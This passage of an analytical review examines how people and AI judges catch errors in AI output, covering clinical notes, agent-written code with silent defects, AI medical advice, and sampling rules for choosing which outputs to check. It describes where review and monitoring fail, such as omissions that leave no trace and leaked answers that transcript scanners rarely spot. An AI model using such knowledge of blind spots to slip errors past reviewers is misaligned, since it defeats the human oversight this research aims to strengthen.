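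Answering before seeing the AI's advice didn't help. In the last block, people who answered first ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Individuals varied so much that this gap could be chance, so the trial doesn't show that answering first does harm. But people who answered first were about as accurate in their initial answers at the end of the trial as at the start. They could still hear the difference between a healthy heart and a diseased one, and then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

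These participants had good evidence that the system was failing. The doctor in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, would disagree with a 96% accurate system on about two recordings in ten, and with a system that is always wrong on eight in ten. Yet after the trial only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

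The participants also reduced accuracy when the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct advice. Over-reliance can't explain those rejections. The participants had trouble telling good advice from bad, and being more suspicious of the AI wouldn't fix that.

The trial was short, and the decline was faster than most real malfunctions would be. The mismatch between sound and picture may have confused people as well as warned them, which makes the last block harder to interpret. Doctors in a clinic would have other information about the patient, but they would also be busier and more tired. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that answering first will protect reviewers from a system's mistakes.

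### What an average can hide

Even if reviewers miss errors of every kind equally often, severe errors still get through. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, ten severe ones account for about half of the potential harm. Reviewers who miss two thirds of all errors will miss six or seven of those ten. Catching three more of them would prevent as much harm as catching 300 more minor errors, so severity still matters when deciding where to improve review.

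A high average miss rate also doesn't show that reviewers miss minor and severe errors at the same rate. If they miss two thirds of the minor errors in that example, the ordinary miss rate will be about two thirds whether they catch all ten severe errors or none, so a figure like the one from Biro's experiment is compatible with either.

There is some evidence that averages can hide such a difference. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared teams that checked whether published findings in quantitative social science were reproducible. AI-assisted teams did no worse than human-only teams on most measures, but they tended to detect fewer major errors. This is an association, and it concerns errors in published research, not in AI output.

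Brodeur and colleagues could see this because they looked at major errors separately. Biro and colleagues' experiment included only four errors, so it couldn't have established a link between harm and detectability even with thousands of physicians. Any difference in miss rates could come from another feature of those drafts, such as how familiar the condition was. A convincing test would need dozens of errors at each level of severity.

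The teacher experiment had many participants, but every error was three points. It could show whether teachers treat harsh and generous marks differently, but it's debatable which is worse for a student. Goulas and colleagues propose varying the size of the error and testing marks close to the line between passing and failing. Testing those marks would come closer to measuring the effect of harm, because a small error matters much more when it decides whether a student passes.

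The heart-sound trial could have provided a limited test. In 12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong, it called a normal heart abnormal, which would usually lead to an unnecessary examination. In the other eight, it called an abnormal heart normal, which could leave a disease untreated. The published accuracy figures combine the two kinds of error, but the data are public, so anyone could separate them. The last block has five errors of each kind, or 240 judgements of each. If the judgements were independent, they would be enough to detect a difference in catch rates of about 13 percentage points. A difference could still arise because one set of recordings was easier to classify.

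Shi and colleagues didn't grade their questions by harm, but their data could support a much better test. Sonnet got nearly 1,400 of the questions wrong, and independent judges could rate how much damage each wrong answer could do. If half the answers counted as more harmful, the test would probably detect a difference of about seven percentage points between the two halves in how often people corrected them.

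The robot tasks come closest to such a comparison. With Sonnet's help, people wrongly approved about 19% of the detailed unsafe plans, up from 10% without help. With Gemini's help, they approved about 15%. They also became more accurate on safe plans. We would expect both changes if the help simply made people more willing to approve any plan, so the results don't show that people overlooked the more dangerous plans in particular. Testing that would require comparing the unsafe plans with each other, to see whether people approved plans that could start a fire more or less often than plans that could break a plate.

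## Whether harmful errors are the ones that look right

Fox and colleagues audited three AI note-taking products, and two of them included physical examination findings in their notes of telephone consultations. A doctor cannot physically examine a patient by telephone, but many consultation notes contain examination findings, so these looked normal. A colleague who read the notes later would assume that the doctor had observed the findings.

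The four views disagree most about harmful errors that look right. Training and earlier review will leave many harmful errors in place if those errors tend to look right, but reviewers should catch most of them if they tend to look wrong.

Plausibility makes reviewers miss a larger share of serious errors than of trivial ones only if plausible errors are both harder to catch and more harmful on average than implausible ones. If they are harder to catch but no more harmful, plausibility helps trivial errors get through as much as serious ones.

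An error is plausible if it looks correct to someone who hasn't checked it against the facts. Researchers have to decide which errors are plausible without looking at which ones reviewers missed, or the claim that reviewers miss plausible errors becomes true by definition.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, code can look right because it passes a set of tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to write six short functions with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and failed the supplied tests in another two. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions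 that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

One task was to calculate what each member of a gym-like business owed. Every charge was marked as approved, refunded or cancelled, and the program had to subtract refunds from the total. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. If a member pays $50 for a class and gets a full refund, the total should be zero, but the code gives $50.

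A careful person could easily miss this defect. The code gives the right total for an example with only approved charges and for one with a cancelled charge. Someone who tries both will have more reason to trust the code, although it is still wrong. To find the defect, a reviewer has to try an example with a refund or compare the code with the requirement about refunds. Nine of the 12 people whose code had this defect fixed it.

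The other silent defects were harder to find. The consequences in the table are plausible guesses, since Dissanayake and colleagues didn't grade the defects by harm.

| Silent defect | Likely consequence | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| The code ignores refunds | Members seem to owe too much | 9 of 12 |
| Labels that differ only in capital letters stay separate | Untidy lists | 6 of 12 |
| The waiting list uses the request that comes first in the file, not the earliest one | Someone loses their place | 5 of 11 |
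| A machine's status comes from the first reading in the file, not the latest one | Staff may think a broken machine works | 4 of 12 |
| A member who attends several classes appears in only one | Wrong attendance records | 3 of 12 |
| Classes that follow each other in the same room become one class | A confusing timetable | 1 of 12 |

All six defects passed the supplied tests, but the share of people who fixed them ranged from 8% to 75%, so passing the tests is a poor guide to how hard a particular defect is to find. The fix rate also had no obvious relationship to harm, though six defects are too few to show a trend. People were best at fixing the defect that cost members money, but only a third fixed the one that could conceivably injure somebody.

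In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants left a silent defect in the code, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their ratings would have been little help in finding the faulty code.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the supplied tests. In 23 cases the checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, participants tested for a sensible risk that wasn't the real one. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and they recognised the defect in 30 of them. People were therefore fairly good at recognising a silent defect once they had the evidence. They usually missed it because nothing had prompted them to produce that evidence, rather than through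 laziness.

The experiment doesn't show how much more often people miss silent defects than visible ones. Participants couldn't move on until their code passed the tests, so they had to deal with the visible failures, and a comment explained what was wrong. A fair comparison would have let them hand in failing code.

Reviewers also seem to catch more silent defects when they are suspicious. After participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the other three. One said that failing a task they had expected to pass made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in the second half, participants' checks were better aimed and they were more likely to understand the results, but they didn't check more often. People who had just dealt with a visible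 failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, while those who had a correct task in between fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference may not replicate.

More skilled programmers also did better, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Another participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. If that is typical, people would miss fewer silent defects in code they knew could hurt someone.

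### Misread abbreviations and smooth mistranslations

A trial in a children's emergency department is a better test of plausibility because it compared two kinds of error in the same AI drafts. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

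When a model expands an abbreviation wrongly, the result can look normal. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. If the model picks the wrong one, the doctor still sees a real medical term where they expect one. An unsupported addition is easier to notice because it mentions something the doctor never wrote.

The gap between 82% and 27% is very unlikely to be due to chance if the errors were independent. They may not have been, since the model could have misread the same abbreviation in several drafts. Doctors may also have overlooked some wrongly expanded abbreviations because these are usually shorter than added statements. The gap is still good evidence that doctors who are clearly reading and editing a draft can remove most of one kind of error and leave most of another.

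None of the trial's 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. Doctors had left 16 wrong expansions uncorrected, so these errors seem to have been plausible, easy to miss and fairly harmless. But finding no serious discrepancy in 58 AI-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would be alarming in a busy hospital.

Machine translation researchers noticed a similar problem before today's language models existed. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 American adults five translated news passages. Everyone saw good translations of four of them. The translation of the fifth was good for some participants, clumsy for others, and smooth but wrong for the rest. Participants rated how much they trusted each translation, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could change their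 rating.

Martindale and Carpuat expected a fluent but wrong translation to damage trust the most, because readers would discover that it had fooled them. But a clumsy translation damaged trust much more, even though it was closer to the original meaning. So readers reacted mainly to the quality of the English, and didn't fully adjust for this when they saw the correct translation.

This was a small study of trust, with one example of each kind of bad translation. Its participants weren't reviewers, and at first they had nothing to check the translations against. It supports the idea that people use smoothness as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't report how often people catch errors. Martindale and Carpuat also mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because of a mistranslated Facebook post. Like other reported incidents, this one doesn't show how dangerous mistranslations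 usually are.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

Omissions may be the errors that look most plausible. If an AI system leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's note, every remaining sentence can be true and sensible.

AI models that act as reviewers, or *AI judges*, are very bad at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. The judges read the transcript of the consultation as well as the note. Fox and colleagues measured how often each of eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower than the clean one. The designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in a clinic,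 no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

The judges had the transcript, which contained the missing facts. Fox and colleagues think they failed because a question like "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Rewording the question and taking a vote among several answers didn't help much. The two automated checkers mentioned earlier did better because they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though they still missed most of the notes with omissions. The programmers also did much better when they had something specific to test.

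Both checkers failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. Such omissions are especially hard to detect but probably less harmful than most. If an examination finding is missing from the examination section but appears in the doctor's conclusions, a later reader can still find it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. Each system caught between 30 and 71 errors, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study's plan in advance and reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

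Litvak's result is weaker evidence than it sounds. His first set of errors was too easy to catch, and he made the test harder partly by deleting text, so it isn't surprising that the hardest errors were deletions. He doesn't give the total number of omissions, which we would need to compare miss rates. He also didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments.

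It isn't clear that human reviewers have the same weakness. Bedi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags possible errors in AI-written medical summaries. Clinicians who worked without the flags found 50.4% of the omissions. This looks like the judges' worst score of 50%, but the two numbers measure different things. A reviewer who never flags anything catches 0% of omissions, yet would score 50% on Fox's pairs if ties counted as half. For a reviewer who either flags or passes each document, the two measures are related like this:

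**share of pairs ranked correctly = (1 + catch rate − false alarm rate) / 2**

A reviewer with a 50.4% catch rate and no false alarms would rank 75% of pairs correctly. If the reviewer also flagged 20% of complete documents, the figure would be 65%. It would fall to 50% only if the reviewer flagged complete documents as often as incomplete ones. So the clinicians may well have been better than the AI judges. But this conversion is rough, because the documents were different and because the 50.4% is a share of individual omissions, while Fox's score is a share of notes with one omission each.

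To find out whether omissions are harder for people to catch than false statements, we would need to compare how many of each the same clinicians catch in the same documents. The physicians in Biro's study missed both at similar rates, but there were only two errors of each kind. People might catch omissions better than AI judges do, because a doctor who was in the room remembers some of what the patient said, and an experienced doctor knows that a note about antibiotics should mention allergies. Such memory or experience is much like a list of facts to look for, which a reviewer who wasn't there and doesn't know the field lacks.

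People may also leave out facts on purpose. When Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians the software's flags, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79.0% of omissions. But clinicians highlighted only about half of the passages the software had flagged as omissions, and the number of omissions they highlighted themselves didn't rise reliably. They may have overlooked the flags, or they may not have thought those facts belonged in a summary. If the facts they ignored were mostly unimportant, they caught more than 50.4% of the omissions that mattered.

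### How harmful these errors are

Most evidence about harm comes from audits in which doctors grade errors in AI-written notes. These audits don't directly measure how plausible the errors look, but they separate omissions from false statements.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial note-taking products on recordings of eight consultations performed by actors. It compared the notes with checked transcripts, and four doctors graded each error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, now an old model, to summarize 100 emergency visits, and one physician graded the errors. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the Californian physicians graded errors in notes of their own consultations. In the table, an "invention" is a statement with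 no basis in the consultation or original record.

| Notes | Measure of harm | Omissions | Inventions | Other false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven products, acted consultations | Rated 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 5.3% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| One product, Californian clinics | Rated 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 | 11% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-4, emergency visits | Average on a scale from 0 to 7 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

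In the first two audits, omissions were less likely to be grave than false statements. The difference in California could be due to chance, since only 7 of 64 omissions and 14 of 74 false statements were grave. The physicians there could also grade only the errors they noticed. Draper's comparison with transcripts mostly avoids this problem and is the best evidence of the three.

The emergency summaries are an exception, because inventions were less harmful than omissions, probably because so many of the inventions were routine. Fifteen filled gaps where someone had removed information from the original note to protect privacy, 11 were follow-up arrangements that nobody had made, and 7 were advice about when to return to hospital. These inventions were very plausible, since most discharge summaries contain something similar, and most were fairly harmless. But the worst error in the sample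 was also an invention. GPT-4 filled one of the privacy gaps with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

Omissions still account for much of the serious harm that AI notes could do, because there are so many of them. They made up 84% of the errors that Draper and colleagues found, and 60% of the serious ones. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a separate evaluation of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences, in which the omission rate was 3.45% and the invention rate was 1.47%.

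An example shows why this distinction matters. With Draper's mix, 1,000 errors would include about 838 omissions (44 grave) and 161 false statements (29 grave). The miss rates below are invented.

| Reviewers miss | Grave errors missed | Other errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of omissions, 30% of false statements | 48% | 56% |
| 30% of omissions, 60% of false statements | 42% | 34% |

In the first row, reviewers miss a smaller share of the grave errors than of the others, because the errors they find hard to see, omissions, are mostly minor. Omissions still make up three quarters of the grave errors that get through, so looking only at those would wrongly suggest that the most harmful errors are the hardest to see. In the second row, reviewers miss a larger share of the grave errors, because they are worse at catching false statements, which are more often grave. Whether harm and detectability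 are linked in AI notes therefore depends partly on whether people find omissions harder to catch than false statements, and the human evidence on that is unclear.

### Harm from AI medical advice

An AI system that gives advice can also omit something, such as a test the patient urgently needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured such omissions using 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and 1,000 variations on them. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, so both missing and inappropriate recommendations counted as errors.

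The 24 systems in the main analysis gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so leaving something out can be as dangerous as saying something wrong. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing. That advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, all through omission.

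Omissions can make up most severe errors without being worse on average. Suppose 900 of 1,000 errors are omissions, including 40 of the 50 severe errors. Omissions then make up 80% of the severe errors, but only 4.4% of omissions are severe, compared with 10% of commissions. To tell whether omissions are worse or only more common, we need their share of all errors as well as of severe ones. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what AI models leave out of medical answers, has a similar limitation. All six models had a higher average harm score for omissions than for commissions, but because the scores are averaged across answers, more frequent omissions would raise the average even if each one were no more serious.

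Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 American physicians, who wrote plans for some of the cases with and without AI help. The physicians did better with help, but they often left out good AI recommendations that would have improved their plans. So people who review AI advice can introduce omissions of their own, and checking only the AI's advice wouldn't reveal them.

One experiment compared errors at different levels of harm, but the errors were a clinician's and the reviewers were AI models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a case along with a clinician's harmful suggestion. Fourteen of them repeated suggestions less often at each higher level of harm. One version of GPT-5 repeated 59% of the mildly harmful suggestions and 26% of the potentially fatal ones. We would expect this pattern if more harmful advice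 looked less plausible, but the models may simply have been more cautious about advice that could kill someone. Doctors may also react differently to a suggestion from an AI.

### Why plausibility and harm might go together

Plausible errors are arguably more harmful, since a nurse may follow a believable but wrong instruction, while nobody can act on a recommendation that makes no sense. But this argument is mostly about the harm that errors actually cause, since the nonsensical recommendation does less damage only because somebody notices the problem.

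The same confusion could affect severity ratings. A doctor rating the harm an absurd error would do if it stayed in a note may give it a low score, expecting the next reader to spot it. A plausible error that could do the same damage would get a higher score. Plausible errors would then seem more harmful partly because the ratings already reflected how easy the errors were to spot.

Whether errors that look right have less potential for harm depends on the kind of error. Larger errors in quantities usually look stranger and do more damage, so the plausible ones should usually be less harmful. Other errors, such as naming the wrong knee, look equally normal however much harm they could do. An omission also looks the same whether the missing fact is an allergy or a hobby, unless the reviewer knows which facts to expect.

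The examples that Taylor and colleagues give suggest the same thing, since they include plausible errors at every level of harm. At the highest level, one note told a patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, when this wasn't the plan, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed. Both would look normal to someone who hadn't been at the consultation. So would several errors at level 2, such as the wrong type of ovarian tumour or a blood test "in 1 week" instead of a week before the next appointment.

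There is fairly good evidence that reviewers miss plausible errors more often. The discharge trial shows this for two kinds of error in the same drafts, and the programming experiment helps to explain it, since people seldom look for evidence against something that seems to work. The evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often is strong for AI judges but unclear for people. The claim that plausible errors are more harmful is an inference, because none of these studies rated the same errors for both plausibility and potential harm. The closest evidence is mixed, and in clinical notes it mostly suggests that the average omission is less harmful.

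The claim is most believable for output that people have already reviewed. Reviewers who concentrate on serious errors catch the obvious ones, so the serious errors they miss mostly look right. None of the audits of clinical notes tested this, because they all graded uncorrected AI drafts.

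## How to choose which AI outputs people check

AI systems produce far more than people can read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single task in a test of an AI agent can involve 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of several hundred novels. Reviewers therefore have to choose which outputs to check. If the harmful errors that remain mostly look right, reviewers who pick the outputs that look wrong will tend to miss them.

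People check outputs to stop errors and to estimate how much harm the unchecked outputs contain. A rule for choosing which outputs to check can suit one purpose and be bad for the other.

### Four rules

Random checking gives every output the same chance of review, so it excludes no kind of error and works well for estimating error rates. But a team that checks 1% of outputs at random leaves about 99% of errors unreviewed, whether minor or deadly.

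Reviewers stop more errors per hour by checking outputs that look suspicious, provided those outputs are more likely to be wrong. The AI system's own confidence is one possible signal. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that models were generally right more often when they reported more confidence. But on questions that involved images, all eight models they tested were overconfident on average, the worst by almost 60 percentage points. Reviewers who read only low-confidence answers would miss the mistakes that models made with high confidence.

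Another AI system can read everything and flag possible errors, but how many it finds depends on the system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports overall catch rates from 1.7% to 81% on machine-learning papers. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that read records of agents taking tests to find flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. Individual scanners caught between 17% and 93% of the flaws that people confirmed, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

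A scanner can't flag a problem that leaves no trace in what it reads. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the answers, the records rarely showed this clearly. But flags can also reveal what experts overlook. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a reference solution that dropped two samples, a step the instructions didn't mention. All five AI models flagged it, but the expert review did not record it, probably because the solution's author knew why the samples were dropped.

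The remaining rule is to check the outputs where an error would do the most harm. This works even when the error doesn't look wrong, so it can cover errors that the previous two rules leave out. But it can miss harmful errors in tasks that nobody thought dangerous. For example, the London patient's false diagnoses came from the routine processing of a letter about tonsillitis.

### What a clean random sample shows

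Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random outputs and find no severe errors. If a share *p* of outputs contain one, and reviewers catch a share *s* of those they see, then each check finds a severe error with probability *p* × *s*. The chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when errors are rare:

**95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of checks × catch rate)**

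If perfect reviewers check 3,000 outputs and find no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe errors is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. If reviewers catch only 30% of severe errors, the same 3,000 checks are equivalent to 900 perfect ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 300. A hospital group with a million AI-written notes a year could then have more than 3,000 severe errors in them.

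Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to plan their review. To rule out a flaw in more than 5% of an agent's runs, they needed 59 clean records if reviewers never missed a flaw and 119 if they missed half. Those numbers are manageable because 5% is a high rate, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks by perfect reviewers, or 100,000 by reviewers who catch 30% of flaws.

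If 1 in 10,000 outputs contains a severe error, a random sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including one. Reviewers who catch 30% of such errors have about a 9% chance of finding one in the sample, so they would probably report no severe errors whether or not the system makes them.

The catch rate in the formula has to be the rate for severe errors, and a sample in which reviewers found none gives no information about that rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the side effects of treatments, similarly advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Estimating how many errors reviewers missed requires another method, such as planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch.

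The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, but AI systems often repeat a mistake. Vets have the same problem because animals in one herd tend to be infected together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*, where *b* is the number of animals sampled per herd and *ρ* is the correlation within a herd. If the 3,000 outputs came from 30 templates, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 275 independent outputs. Even with perfect reviewers, the bound would be about 1 in 90.

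The bound needs to be lower for more harmful errors. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how countries show that their cattle are free of a disease. One approach is to multiply the probability of missing an infection by what the miss would cost, add the cost of testing, and choose the programme with the lowest total. By that standard, a bound of 1 in 300 might be acceptable for typos but not for fatal doses.

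### Checking more where harm varies most

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random sampling gives an unbiased but very uncertain estimate of the error rate when errors are rare. In theory, the best estimate would come from sampling only the faulty outputs, but that would require already knowing which outputs are faulty.

*Stratified sampling* is a practical compromise. Reviewers sort the outputs into groups, here by how much harm an error could do, and check a random sample from each group. The following rule, known as Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate of total harm for a fixed number of checks:

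**checks in a group = all checks × (group's size × its spread of harm) ÷ (sum of size × spread over all groups)**

The spread is the standard deviation of harm across a group's outputs, counting correct outputs as zero harm. Suppose a clinic can check 500 of 10,000 outputs, and its reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check.

| Group | Outputs | Share with an error | Harm per error | Spread | Checks in proportion to size | Checks under the formula |
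|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.3 | 450 | 81 |
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 2% | 100 | 14 | 50 | 419 |

The formula gives 84% of the checks to the high-stakes group, which is a tenth of the outputs, although errors are five times rarer there. The total potential harm is 2,900. Checking each group in proportion to its size gives a nearly useless estimate of this total, with a standard error of about 1,930, because the sample contains on average just one of the 20 severe errors. The formula reduces the standard error to about 600, which proportional checking would need around 3,500 checks to match.

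The clinic must then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all outputs. Suppose reviewers find eight errors in each group. The raw error rate is 16 in 500, or 3.2%, but this mostly reflects the high-stakes group. The weighted rate is 9.1%, close to the true 9.2%.

These gains come mainly from the unequal harm of errors, and are much smaller when every error counts the same. Choi and colleagues simulated 200 checks of one model's answers, grouped by its confidence. The typical error in estimating its accuracy was 2.41 percentage points with Neyman allocation and 2.46 with proportional checking. Taking equal numbers from each group was much worse, at 4.56, because some groups were tiny. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studied a design in which an AI judge rates everything and people rate a sample. Having people rate a larger share of some groups than others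 reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%, in a case where the judge was much more reliable in one group than in the other.

Neyman allocation is risky because the clinic has to know the spreads in advance. If it used a pilot of 50 high-stakes outputs to estimate their spread, the pilot would contain no errors 36% of the time. The spread would then appear to be zero, and the formula would assign no checks to the most dangerous group. The clinic would be safer assuming a plausible error rate until it has enough evidence for a lower one.

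If the clinic only wanted to stop harm, it would use all 500 checks on high-stakes outputs. It would then see ten of the 20 severe errors on average, compared with about eight under the formula, but would learn nothing about the other 9,000 outputs.

### Judging the stakes

People have to choose which outputs to check before they know which are wrong, and the text of an output can mislead them. In Biro's experiment, the AI-drafted reply that dismissed a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug would look like routine advice. Only the task, a parent asking about a sick child, shows how much could depend on the answer. So they have to choose based on what the AI system was given and what people will do with the result.

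An invented statement can also make a routine task dangerous, as it did in London. It therefore makes sense to judge the stakes from the task first, then move an output to a higher group if its content is alarming, but never to a lower one because its content is reassuring.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that sorting by context is possible on a large scale. The company had its model Claude rate almost a million actions by AI agents, using the instructions and conversation that led to each one. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a team that could check 1% of actions could check all of those.

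That depends on Claude having sorted the actions correctly, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Claude also rated each action separately, so it could have missed harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps. People now seem to be less involved in harder work. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, though complex tasks aren't necessarily the most harmful.

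### A simulation of food-assistance payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared several of these rules in a simulation. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate measures dollars paid wrongly, not the number of wrong payments, so it weights errors by financial harm. Caseworkers and applicants, not AI, made the errors, but the states have the same problem of choosing which cases to check.

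In the simulation, reviewers check cases before payment. Under one rule, they start with the cases a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. Under another, they check only discrepancies an AI system flagged. Under a combined rule, they check the flagged discrepancies first and then search the unflagged cases, again starting with those most likely to contain an error.

Twenty-six states and Washington, D.C., began at 6% or above. AI flags alone brought 19 of these 27 jurisdictions below 6%, risk scores brought 25 below, and the combination brought 26 below. Where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags while the state was still above 6%. The remaining errors included income that applicants had never reported, which nothing in the file would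 reveal. Ordinary review of unflagged cases found some of these errors.

All of this depends on assumptions, because Chohlas-Wood did not test a real AI system or real reviewers.

| Assumption | Ordinary check | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each part of a case | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | All kinds | Those visible in the file |

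He also assumed that the AI system would flag 80% of the visible errors and that 80% of its flags would be right. His most questionable assumption is that a ten-minute check has a 50% chance of exposing undisclosed income, because the auditors who originally found these errors had interviewed households again and collected new information. The simulation therefore shows how useful ordinary review would be if it could find errors that the AI can't flag, but it doesn't show that ordinary review can find them.

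Changing the assumptions shows more reliably that letting the AI system detect a wider range of problems helped much more than making it better at catching visible errors. When it flagged every visible error instead of 80%, flags alone succeeded in 21 jurisdictions instead of 19. When it could also detect unreported and withheld information, flags alone succeeded in all 27.

Under the combined rule, reviewers who checked a flag didn't search the rest of that case, so they could check a small error and miss a larger one in the same file. This was one reason Washington, D.C., narrowly missed the threshold. Letting reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought D.C. below 6%, but usually raised costs elsewhere.

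### More checks or deeper checks

In the formula for the upper bound, doubling the number of checks has the same effect as doubling the catch rate. But if reviewers can't see a certain kind of error, its catch rate is zero, and no number of checks will find it or show that it is absent.

Quick checks can still catch more severe errors than deep checks in the same amount of time. Suppose 1,000 high-stakes outputs contain 20 severe errors, ten of them visible in a quick read and ten hidden. A quick check takes six minutes and catches 90% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones. A deep check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of the visible errors and 70% of the hidden ones. With 100 hours, reviewers can check all the outputs quickly and catch nine errors, or check 200 of them deeply and catch about three, so they should start with the quick checks.

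With another 100 hours, deep checks become the better choice, because 200 of them would catch about 1.6 more errors on average, while repeating the quick checks would catch at most one. The case for using a different kind of check gets stronger as people check a set of outputs more thoroughly.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough, as the students in Wen's experiment showed. New evidence seems to help more, since programmers usually recognised a silent defect once they had produced evidence of it.

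When a run by AI agents fails, its record often already contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would have missed this evidence too. In the other 28% of the runs, a reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the record, such as the result of querying the original database again. An AI model annotated the records. The sample included only failed runs, so we can't tell how often a reviewer would find misleading contradictions in successful ones.

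Having a reviewer repeat a calculation independently is probably the most thorough check, but only if they don't change their result after seeing the AI's. In the heart-sound trial, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice often gave up correct answers afterwards. Having a third person compare the two results would be safer than letting the reviewer revise theirs.

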